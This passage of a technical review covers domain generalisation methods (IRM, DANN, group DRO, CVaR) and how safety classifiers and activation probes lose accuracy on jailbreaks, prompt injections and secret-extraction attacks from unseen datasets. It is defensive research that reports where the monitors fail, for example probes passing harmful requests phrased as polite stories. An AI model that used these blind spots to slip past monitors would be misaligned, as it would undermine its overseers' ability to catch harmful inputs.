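| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

In both training domains, the IRMv1 scores are slightly too high when the signals agree and too low when they disagree. These errors cancel when all the scores are scaled by the same factor, so the slope is zero. Adding more training domains doesn't help if formatting agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each of them.

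With a threshold at zero, all three classifiers decide by content and give identical verdicts, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. An operator who wants fewer false positives would raise the threshold. At 0.4, the classifiers from ordinary training and full IRM still flag every prompt whose content indicates harm, and they miss 10% of harmful prompts in use. The IRMv1 classifier flags a prompt only if both its content and its formatting indicate harm. In use, it catches 9% of harmful prompts and flags 9% of harmless ones, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

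In experiments with neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, so the harm in practice was smaller than the calculation suggests. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* proposes a different penalty.

On the easier of two versions of Colored MNIST, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a test loss of 0.29 for the method it proposes. The better of two ways of running IRMv1 had a loss of 0.47, ordinary training had 0.73, and a classifier designed to ignore colour had 0.24. On the harder version, both IRMv1 runs had a test loss of 0.69, the same as a classifier that gives each of the two classes a 50% probability on every input.

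Even the full version of IRM doesn't guarantee the same error in every domain. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant predictors, one of which has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. IRM picks the other because it does slightly better in all the training domains, but its loss rises to almost 0.50 in other domains. Small samples are also a problem, because measured percentages never match exactly across domains and the strict constraint may then leave only a useless classifier.

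Encouragingly, Kamath and colleagues also prove that almost any two training domains are enough to identify every invariant predictor over a finite set of inputs, if a few numbers describe how domains differ and the data changes with those numbers in a sufficiently regular ("analytic") way. Continuous change alone doesn't guarantee this, even with infinitely many training domains.

### Datasets with only one kind of text

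Aligning features across domains can also match harmful inputs in one domain with harmless inputs in another, which matters directly for safety data. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the domains have equal shares of each label. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are harmful. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are harmful. A single rule, "flag everything between −½ and 1½", classifies every input correctly. If the feature extractor shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1, their features match perfectly, but the harmful half of each domain overlaps the harmless half of the other. Any classifier that uses these features then has error rates in the two domains that add up to 100%.

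If the domains differ in how much harm they contain, perfect alignment always costs accuracy:

1. When the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier flags the same share u of inputs in both.
2. If a share q of a domain is harmful, the overall error there is at least the gap between u and q, because every surplus or missing flag is a mistake.
3. For two domains with harmful shares q₁ and q₂, the two errors therefore add up to at least the gap between q₁ and q₂.

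Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound on the combined error of a classifier whose features are aligned across two datasets with different label rates. If one dataset is 50% harmful and another 1%, perfect alignment forces the two error rates to add up to at least 49 percentage points. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, extend the bound to imperfect alignment, where the minimum error falls as the two feature distributions move further apart. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine alignment with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ.

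Suppose a developer aligns a dataset of attacks with a dataset of ordinary chats. The classifier then flags the same share of both, so its miss rate and false positive rate always sum to one. If it catches 70% of the attacks, it also flags 70% of the ordinary chats.

IRM fails in the opposite direction on the same data. Every prompt in the attack dataset is harmful and every prompt in the chat dataset is harmless, whatever its features. Any feature value that occurs in both datasets therefore predicts opposite labels in them, so only features that completely separate the datasets satisfy the constraint. Writing style may separate them better than content does, in which case IRM favours the shortcut it was meant to remove.

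Less extreme differences in label rates also cause problems for IRM. In the first example, 75% of prompts with harmful-looking content are harmful when half of all prompts are. If only 1% of all prompts are harmful, that figure falls to 2.9%, so IRM would reject content as a signal because of label shift alone. Developers can avoid this by resampling each dataset to the same share of harmful prompts, but only if every dataset contains both harmful and harmless prompts. For an attack dataset, developers would need to collect harmless prompts from the same writers, or the same language model, in the same style.

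### What the benchmarks found

Early papers on these methods often reported gains over ordinary training (ERM), but they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions. They tested nine methods, including ERM, DANN and IRM, on seven image collections, holding out one domain at a time for testing. They tried 20 random settings of each method per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art across the collections. On PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier result they list. Part of that gain probably comes from using a larger network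 than most earlier work used.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without data from the test domain. IRMv1 has one such setting, the penalty weight λ, and its right value depends on the shift that the developer can't see.

Defenders of invariance can reply that DomainBed mostly tests covariate shift. In every collection except Colored MNIST, a new domain changes the images but probably not the rule that links an image to its label. Under covariate shift, the full input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM has no unreliable signal to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expected ordinary training to do well when people label what they see, because the input then causes the label.

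In moderation, if annotators read each prompt and apply a written policy, the text causes the label, and ordinary training on varied data has a good chance of generalising. If the label instead records where a prompt came from, such as a collection of known attacks, the source affects both style and label, and the relation between them can change from one source to another. Invariance training is more likely to help in that case, but these datasets often contain only one kind of text.

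Research on toxic comments gives the idea some support. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on biased samples of online comments and tested them on samples without that bias. Classifiers trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) were more accurate and fairer than those trained in the ordinary way. However, the researchers created the shift themselves, so the result is little evidence about shifts that nobody has identified. Seven fixes of this general kind failed on prompt-attack classifiers.

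### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues try to explain why methods with careful theory behind them rarely beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They ask when a classifier can be optimal in every domain, including those absent from its training data, and distinguish the necessary conditions for this from the sufficient ones.

The classifier must be optimal in every training domain, and its features must keep all the information the input contains about the true causes of the label. If the features lose some of that information, no classifier built on them can be optimal everywhere.

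Being optimal in every training domain becomes sufficient if one of three further conditions holds:

- The features depend only on the causes of the label.
- The training domains cover every combination of causes and unreliable features.
- The classifier is also optimal on every altered version of the data that leaves the causes intact.

A developer with only a few domains can't verify any of these conditions. Vuong and colleagues argue that the usual methods promote a sufficient condition for generalisation but violate a necessary one in the process. DANN, for example, loses accuracy in the training domains when label rates differ between them. IRM doesn't have this problem, but Vuong and colleagues see little advantage in it over ERM when there are few domains.

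Their own method, SRA, aligns domains only among inputs that receive the same prediction, which removes the conflict with label rates. They also tested SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training. They interpret this averaging as helping the features keep more information. The table gives accuracy on five DomainBed collections.

| Method | Average of five collections | DomainNet only |
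|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 40.9% |
| IRM | 61.6% | 33.9% |
| DANN | 62.6% | 38.3% |
| SRA | 64.6% | 44.5% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 46.5% |
| SWAD with IRM | 65.4% | 39.9% |
| SWAD with DANN | 66.8% | 45.7% |
| SWAD with SRA | 67.9% | 47.6% |

Most of IRM's deficit relative to ERM comes from DomainNet, one of the five collections. SWAD, which doesn't use domain labels to look for invariance, gained more over ERM than SRA did. In Vuong and colleagues' own results, SRA scored 76.4% on VLCS, another of the five, and DANN scored 78.6%, which contradicts their claim that SRA beats the other methods on every collection.

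The theory also makes two assumptions that exclude the hard cases. One is that, once the causes are known, nothing else in the input helps predict the label. Formatting in the first example does help, which is why ordinary training relied on it. The other is that the training domains together contain every value of the causes. A filter trained on traffic without malware questions doesn't meet this assumption, and once a developer has collected and labelled such questions, ordinary training can use them too.

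## Does training for the worst group protect groups nobody listed?

A developer who can't find a signal that holds in every setting can try to do acceptably well on each group in a list. Training for the worst group on the list gives an exact guarantee for any mixture of the listed groups, however much their proportions change. It guarantees nothing for a group that isn't such a mixture, and can raise the error on that group.

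### Worst-group risk

A group is a part of the data that someone has defined in advance, usually by combining the label with another attribute. "Harmful requests in Portuguese" and "harmless requests that mention malware" could be two groups. If R_g(f) is the risk of a classifier f on group g, its worst-group risk is

max over the listed groups g of R_g(f).

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises a classifier's average training loss in its worst group. This is the min-max rule used for randomly drawn domains, applied to a fixed list of groups.

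Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats two steps:

1. Take an example from some group and compute its loss. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
2. Adjust the classifier to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the classifier improves on them. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0.5. With η = 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to 54% and 46%. If the losses stayed the same for 20 rounds, the group with the higher loss would have 95% of the weight.

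### Why large networks need regularisation

Large networks can make this reweighting pointless. A network that fits every training example perfectly has near-zero training loss in every group, so it is nearly optimal for both ordinary training and group DRO. It can still do badly on new examples from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. With standard settings, both methods classified almost every training image correctly but reached only 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group.

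The remedy was regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training's fell to 37.8%. A network that can't fit every training example must get some wrong, and under ordinary training those errors are concentrated in the small groups.

The penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, a text benchmark that tests whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Stopping training early did help, and group DRO then reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

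### Any mixture of the listed groups

Suppose a new setting contains the listed groups in unknown proportions q₁, q₂, …, which add up to 1, and that each group looks the same inside as before. The risk there is a weighted average of the group risks:

risk in the new setting = q₁R₁(f) + q₂R₂(f) + … ≤ max over g of R_g(f).

The guarantee holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. The limit is exact, because a setting made up entirely of the worst group reaches it. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer trained the classifier, so it applies equally to ordinary training, and group DRO is only meant to lower the limit.

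If every group contains only harmful or only harmless inputs, the same argument limits misses and false positives separately. The miss rate on any mixture of harmful groups is at most the highest miss rate among them, and the same holds for the false positive rate on harmless groups. If a classifier's miss rate is below 5% in every harmful group, its developer doesn't need to predict which of those groups a new product will attract.

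The guarantee requires the mix of examples within each group to stay the same, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested violations of this condition on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the mix of species within the smallest group changed, most existing methods lost notable worst-group accuracy. In moderation, "malware requests" could remain a listed group for years while the requests in it changed completely.

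### A group outside the mixtures

Suppose a developer lists three kinds of harmful request, equally common in the training data, and can choose between two classifiers. Requests written in a simple cipher are not on the list. The table shows invented miss rates.

| Classifier | Threats | Malware | Drug synthesis | Cipher (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 2% | 20% |
| B | 4% | 5% | 5% | 80% |

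A misses fewer harmful requests than B on average over the three listed groups (4.0% against 4.7%), but choosing by the worst listed group favours B, whose highest miss rate is 5% against 9% for A. B therefore misses at most 5% of harmful requests on any mixture of these groups.

If 30% of the harmful requests in a new product use the cipher and the rest are spread evenly over the listed groups, A misses 8.8% and B misses 27.3%. As with the malware questions missing from the old traffic, the developer could not have foreseen this from the listed groups.

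Some unlisted groups are also covered. If teenagers send the same requests as everyone else but in different proportions, their requests are a mixture of the listed groups and the limit applies. A smaller group within a listed one gets weaker protection. Suppose 10% of the malware requests are in Portuguese. B's 5% miss rate on malware could come entirely from those requests, so it could miss as many as 50% of them.

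### Hidden groups above a minimum size

The same arithmetic leads to a method that doesn't require a list of groups. A developer can train the classifier to minimise the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. No subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data can have an average loss above CVaR, even if nobody has identified that subpopulation. A subpopulation of exactly that size has the highest possible average loss when it consists of those highest-loss examples. A larger one must also include other examples, which can't raise the average.

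Counting errors instead of a smooth loss gives a simple formula. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction e of the data,

error on any subpopulation of share α or more ≤ e/α, and never more than 100%.

If a classifier misses 1% of all harmful examples, it misses at most 20% of any attack style that makes up at least 5% of those examples. It could miss every example of a style that makes up only 1%.

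A harm that is absent from the data has a share of zero, so no positive α covers it, however small. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows, in examples with hidden subpopulations, that the solution moves from the ordinary average towards the worst subpopulation as α shrinks. But the calculation includes only subpopulations that are in the collected data.

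Very small values of α also make the method depend on a few examples. To cover a harm that makes up 1 in 10,000 of 269,000 training comments, the developer would have to minimise the average loss of the worst 27 comments, many of which could be mislabelled.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, address that problem by defining subpopulations by their inputs only. They replace each example's loss with the expected loss for its input, so that one unusual label matters less. That expected loss is hard to estimate when each input appears only once, so their method assumes that it changes smoothly from one input to the next. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of input features grows. For one choice of settings, its error term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d the number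 of features. If the features are 4,096 activations, going from one example to a million reduces that factor by only 0.3%. Duchi and colleagues observed low worst-case losses even with many features and suspect that the theory is too pessimistic.

### Toxic comments as a test

The most relevant public test is CivilComments, a dataset of 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, uses a version that records which of eight identities each comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each identity gives one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. The 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The test comments come from articles that don't appear in the training data.

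Ordinary training (ERM) gave 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO lowered average accuracy to 89.9% but raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. This version of group DRO balanced four groups, formed by combining the label with whether a comment mentioned Black identity.

Most of the gain came from training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which gave 89.8% and 69.2% with no information about identities. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the ordinary classifier missed many of them. Adding the Black identity groups to the training objective slightly improved accuracy on those groups but reduced it on some groups that the objective didn't list, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people.

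CivilComments was also the only dataset of the ten on which group DRO beat ordinary training (ERM). Group DRO scored lower than ERM on the other nine, which test on new cameras, hospitals, countries or users, among other changes. Some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. These results agree with the theory, since a new hospital is not necessarily a mixture of old ones.

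The 16 listed groups are defined by the identity a comment mentions, not by the identity of its author. A classifier could therefore score well on all 16 and still wrongly flag many posts in African American English, which annotators in earlier studies too often rated as toxic.

### Simpler methods and newer results

Group DRO can overfit small groups, as Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. It also requires a group label for every training example, and later work tried to get the same benefit with fewer labels.

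In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary classifier briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second classifier on data that repeats those examples many times. On CivilComments, the collected errors included 96.9% of the training examples from the group on which ordinary training did worst.

Last-layer retraining keeps a network's learned features and retrains only its final layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the method, arguing that ordinary training already learns the useful features but weights them badly. Training an activation probe is similar because the monitored model stays fixed, so a developer could retrain a probe on rebalanced data with little compute. However, *Is Last Layer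 Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined the method on medical data and found it still susceptible to shortcuts.

*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers and uses them to form the groups for retraining. The table lists its best CivilComments result alongside earlier ones.

| Source | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
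|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDS* | ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| *WILDS* | Balanced labels | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| *WILDS* | Group DRO | 89.9% | 70.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | ERM | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | CVaR | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Just Train Twice | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Group DRO | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| *UNMASK* | ERM | not listed | 55.7% |
| *UNMASK* | Last-layer retraining | not listed | 72.1% |

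The best worst-group accuracy has risen by only about two percentage points since 2020. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also notes that most methods struggle to get beyond the low 70s on this dataset. Its results for a version with only four groups aren't comparable with the figures above. The models behind these figures are small by current standards. *WILDS* used DistilBERT, and *UNMASK* used BERT and RoBERTa, all released in 2018 or 2019. A larger model might do better, but part of the remaining error may come from comments people disagree about.

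Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups matched more elaborate methods on the common benchmarks. Group labels mattered more for choosing among trained models than for training them. Liu and colleagues saw the same dependence with Just Train Twice. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and 40.6% when they chose them by average accuracy. A method that trains without group labels can therefore still depend on someone having listed the right groups for validation.

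Wrong labels are a further weakness, because methods that give more weight to high losses also give more weight to mislabelled examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) added random label errors to CivilComments. With 30% label noise, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 69.0% to 50.1%. The worst-group accuracy of AFR, which reweights examples without group labels in the training data, fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%.

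### Fifty examples per group

The mixture guarantee uses the true risk in each group, which a developer has to estimate from a sample. A classifier that catches all 50 harmful examples in a group could still miss up to 5.8% of harmful examples there, at 95% confidence, by the exact formula that the rule of three approximates. Testing on 100,000 examples from other groups doesn't lower that limit unless the developer assumes that the groups are alike.

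The guarantee for mixtures needs all the group limits to hold at once. If 20 harmful groups share the 5% chance of error, and the classifier catches all 50 test examples from each group, the limit on its miss rate for any mixture of those groups is 11.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 597 examples per group with no misses, or about 12,000 harmful examples in total.

A longer list covers more mixtures but leaves fewer examples for each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a request is in English or contains code, produce 1,024 combinations. A 1% limit requires 299 harmful examples for each combination, or about 306,000 in total, even without the correction for testing many groups. *WILDS* used far fewer groups but still left out comments that mention mental illness because there were too few to measure accuracy reliably, although accuracy on them seemed higher than for the other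 identities. Comments that mention several identities were also too rare to test.

When groups are small, it is hard even to tell which one is worst. Suppose a classifier has a true miss rate of 5% in all 20 groups. With 50 examples from each, there is an 89% chance that at least one group shows a miss rate of 10% or more. A developer who retrains to fix that group is responding to chance, since the group is no worse than the others.

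Training for the worst group can overfit small groups. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with a difference of 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, they added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

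### The cost in false positives

On CivilComments, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points in *WILDS* and by 3.7 in Liu and colleagues' tests. Balancing the labels has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a comment, and since most comments are harmless, even a small drop in average accuracy can mean many extra false positives.

False flags also fall unevenly across identities. *WILDS* reports the accuracy for each identity after training with group DRO on the two labels. The classifier wrongly flagged 27.8% of non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, but only 7.4% of those that mention Christians. It caught 79.6% of toxic comments that mention Black identity and 69.2% of those that mention Christians. If 1% of comments mentioning Black identity were toxic on some platform, fewer than 3% of the flags on such comments would be correct. *Fisher-Glass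 Learning* (2026) fitted a model to CivilComments in about a minute, and its worst group was again non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, with 44.0% accuracy.

The trade-off is harder still when harm is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and 50 of those belong to a neglected group. Cutting the miss rate in that group from 60% to 20% catches 20 more harmful inputs a day. If the change also raises the overall false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds about 10,000 false alarms a day, or 500 for each extra catch. That is probably not worthwhile for mild insults, but it could be for requests about biological weapons, particularly if a second classifier checks the flags before anyone is blocked.

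A developer can build this judgement into the objective. Worst-group accuracy treats a 5% miss rate and a 5% false positive rate as equally bad, but few operators could accept blocking one harmless request in twenty. The developer can instead multiply each harmless group's false positive rate by 50 before taking the maximum. If the maximum is then 5%, the classifier misses at most 5% of harmful inputs and flags at most 0.1% of harmless ones, on any mixture of the listed groups. Certifying the 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 examples from each harmless group, none of them flagged, before any correction for the number of groups.

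## How much do current safety classifiers lose on data from new sources?

Safety classifiers that look almost perfect on data from familiar sources often do much worse on data from new ones. In a 2026 test on 17 public datasets, the AUC of activation probes fell by 8 to 16.5 points, depending on the model they monitored. For one of those models, the probes caught between 43% and 99% of attacks, depending on which dataset was left out of training. Training methods meant to improve generalisation recovered almost none of the loss. Adding the missing kinds of data, or changing how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens, has helped more.

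### One dataset left out at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret such as a password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or tool output that an AI agent reads. Merging two similar datasets left 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

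The classifier is a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin tested it with five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO). Cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. LODO trains on 16 datasets and tests on the one left out.

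| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, an AUC of 0.912 under LODO means that a random attack scored below a random harmless prompt in 8.8% of pairs, 22 times the 0.4% under cross-validation. An ordinary held-out test set did not reveal this drop, because it came from the same sources as the training data. The AUC on that set was 0.997.

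The LODO figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so some of the drop could come from differences in the probes' overall score levels rather than from poor ranking within a dataset. Within the six mixed datasets, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

The paper appeared at an ICLR workshop, where review is usually lighter than for the main conference. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in attacks on AI agents. The datasets are public and Fomin has released the code, so others can check the result.

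### From 43% to 99%

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy. Leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for one of the six and by 25.4 points for another. These differences are approximate because the two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset. Results for single datasets vary just as widely. The table gives a selection for the Llama-3.1-8B probe at a threshold of 0.5.

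| Dataset left out | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool outputs | Catches 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | Catches 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | Catches 79.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | Catches 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | Catches 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | Catches 42.8% |
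| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | Flags 0.4% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied ordinary prompts | Flags 7.6% |
| Enron | Business emails | Flags 17.4% |

The type of attack is a poor predictor of how well a probe will do. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe's detection rate on one is more than twice its rate on the other.

Performance also depends on the monitored model, in ways that are hard to predict. The same kind of probe catches 98.9% of InjecAgent attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. Using a larger model does not reliably help. With Llama-3.3-70B, a probe on a middle layer catches 28.7% of InjecAgent attacks and one on the final layer catches 64.8%. The LODO AUC for Llama-3.3-70B is 0.910, about the same as for Llama-3.1-8B.

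Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out, the share of harmful requests the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Evidently, training on either one had helped the probe recognise requests from the other.

The Yanismiraoui result is the closest the study comes to testing new languages, but those 1,034 prompts differ from the rest in attack style and source as well as language. A low detection rate on them therefore can't show how a classifier would handle a familiar attack translated into Yoruba.

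### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

When a dataset contains only one class, a classifier can label its prompts correctly just by recognising their source. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With raw activations as input, accuracy was 89.1%.

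To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weight a feature gets in the full probe with its weight when one dataset is missing. The retention of feature j is

r_j = min over datasets i of ( weight of j without dataset i / weight of j with all datasets ).

A retention near 1 means no single dataset accounts for the feature's weight. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing, although it was active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B and 44% with Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

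Low retention is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a feature is useless elsewhere. If only one dataset contained attacks through tool outputs, a feature that correctly detected such attacks would also lose its weight when that dataset was missing.

The shortcuts do not explain the gap on their own either. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. The study establishes that probes can identify a prompt's source and that they do worse on new sources, but not how much of the loss comes from their ability to identify the source.

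In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang and colleagues studied probes that detect malicious inputs with over 98% accuracy on familiar data. According to a summary in David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), those probes had learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and failed to generalise. Such a probe would flag a history student's question about bombs and pass a harmful request phrased as a polite story.

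### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six with Llama-3.1-8B and one with Gemma-3-27B.

| Change to the probe or its training | Effect under LODO, in points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training (DANN) | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
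| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, none of the changes is large. Balancing harmful and harmless prompts was unlikely to help much, because the standard probe already balanced them. DANN was unstable, raising accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowering it by 9 on another. Fomin found no settings that were both stable and better overall.

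The most informative failure was removing the directions that identify the dataset, which raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. About 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay in the directions that identify the dataset, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Removing the information that reveals a prompt's source therefore also removes some of the information about whether it is an attack.

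The list omits invariant risk minimisation and group DRO, and Fomin describes the search over settings as reasonable but not exhaustive. Even so, the theory of aligned features would predict this negative result for data in which 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class.

### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin, both at Zenity, changed what the probe reads. They add a short instruction after the user's message that tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the added text, so the reply to the user stays the same. The instruction is 29 tokens long, so it adds little computation.

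They tested the idea under LODO on 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. The table gives the average change in AUC across those nine, compared with adding nothing.

| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
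| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Instructing the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Undefined labels worked about as well as meaningful ones, so the improvement can't come from attack-related words in the instruction. David and Fomin suggest that asking for a classification aligns attacks from different sources along one direction in the activations, where a linear probe can separate them from benign inputs. The AUC rose most where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench with Llama, it rose from 81 to 91.

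The request to read carefully had almost no average effect with Llama, but it cut the AUC on Mosscap from 83 to 63 points while raising it on other datasets. The best wording also differed between types of probe, so an operator has to find it by testing.

This result is more promising than any of the seven fixes, but it may not close half of the original gap, because the two studies measure different things. David and Fomin rank each dataset's attacks against one fixed pool of harmless prompts, so their figures measure performance on new attacks more than on new harmless traffic. They also stress that the gain is in ranking. The scores are no better calibrated, and an operator still has to find a threshold that works on the new source.

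### Probes against production guardrails

If probes lose so much on new sources, other classifiers might be a better choice. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe, tested under LODO, with three text-based alternatives: Prompt Guard 2 (a small Meta classifier for jailbreaks and injections), Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B prompted as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the other classifier. The table gives the share of attacks each one caught.

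| Classifier | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails, code and tables | Secret extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Prompted judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
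| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Each guardrail does well on the attacks it was designed to catch and poorly on others, the same pattern as the probe's losses on missing datasets. On indirect injections at matched false positive rates, the probe beats Llama Guard 3 and the judge but loses to Prompt Guard 2, 20.5% to 37.3%, although Fomin claims in the introduction that it leads all three. The two Meta guardrails could not process the format of the tool-based attacks, while the probe caught 87.9% of them at a false positive rate of 3.0%.

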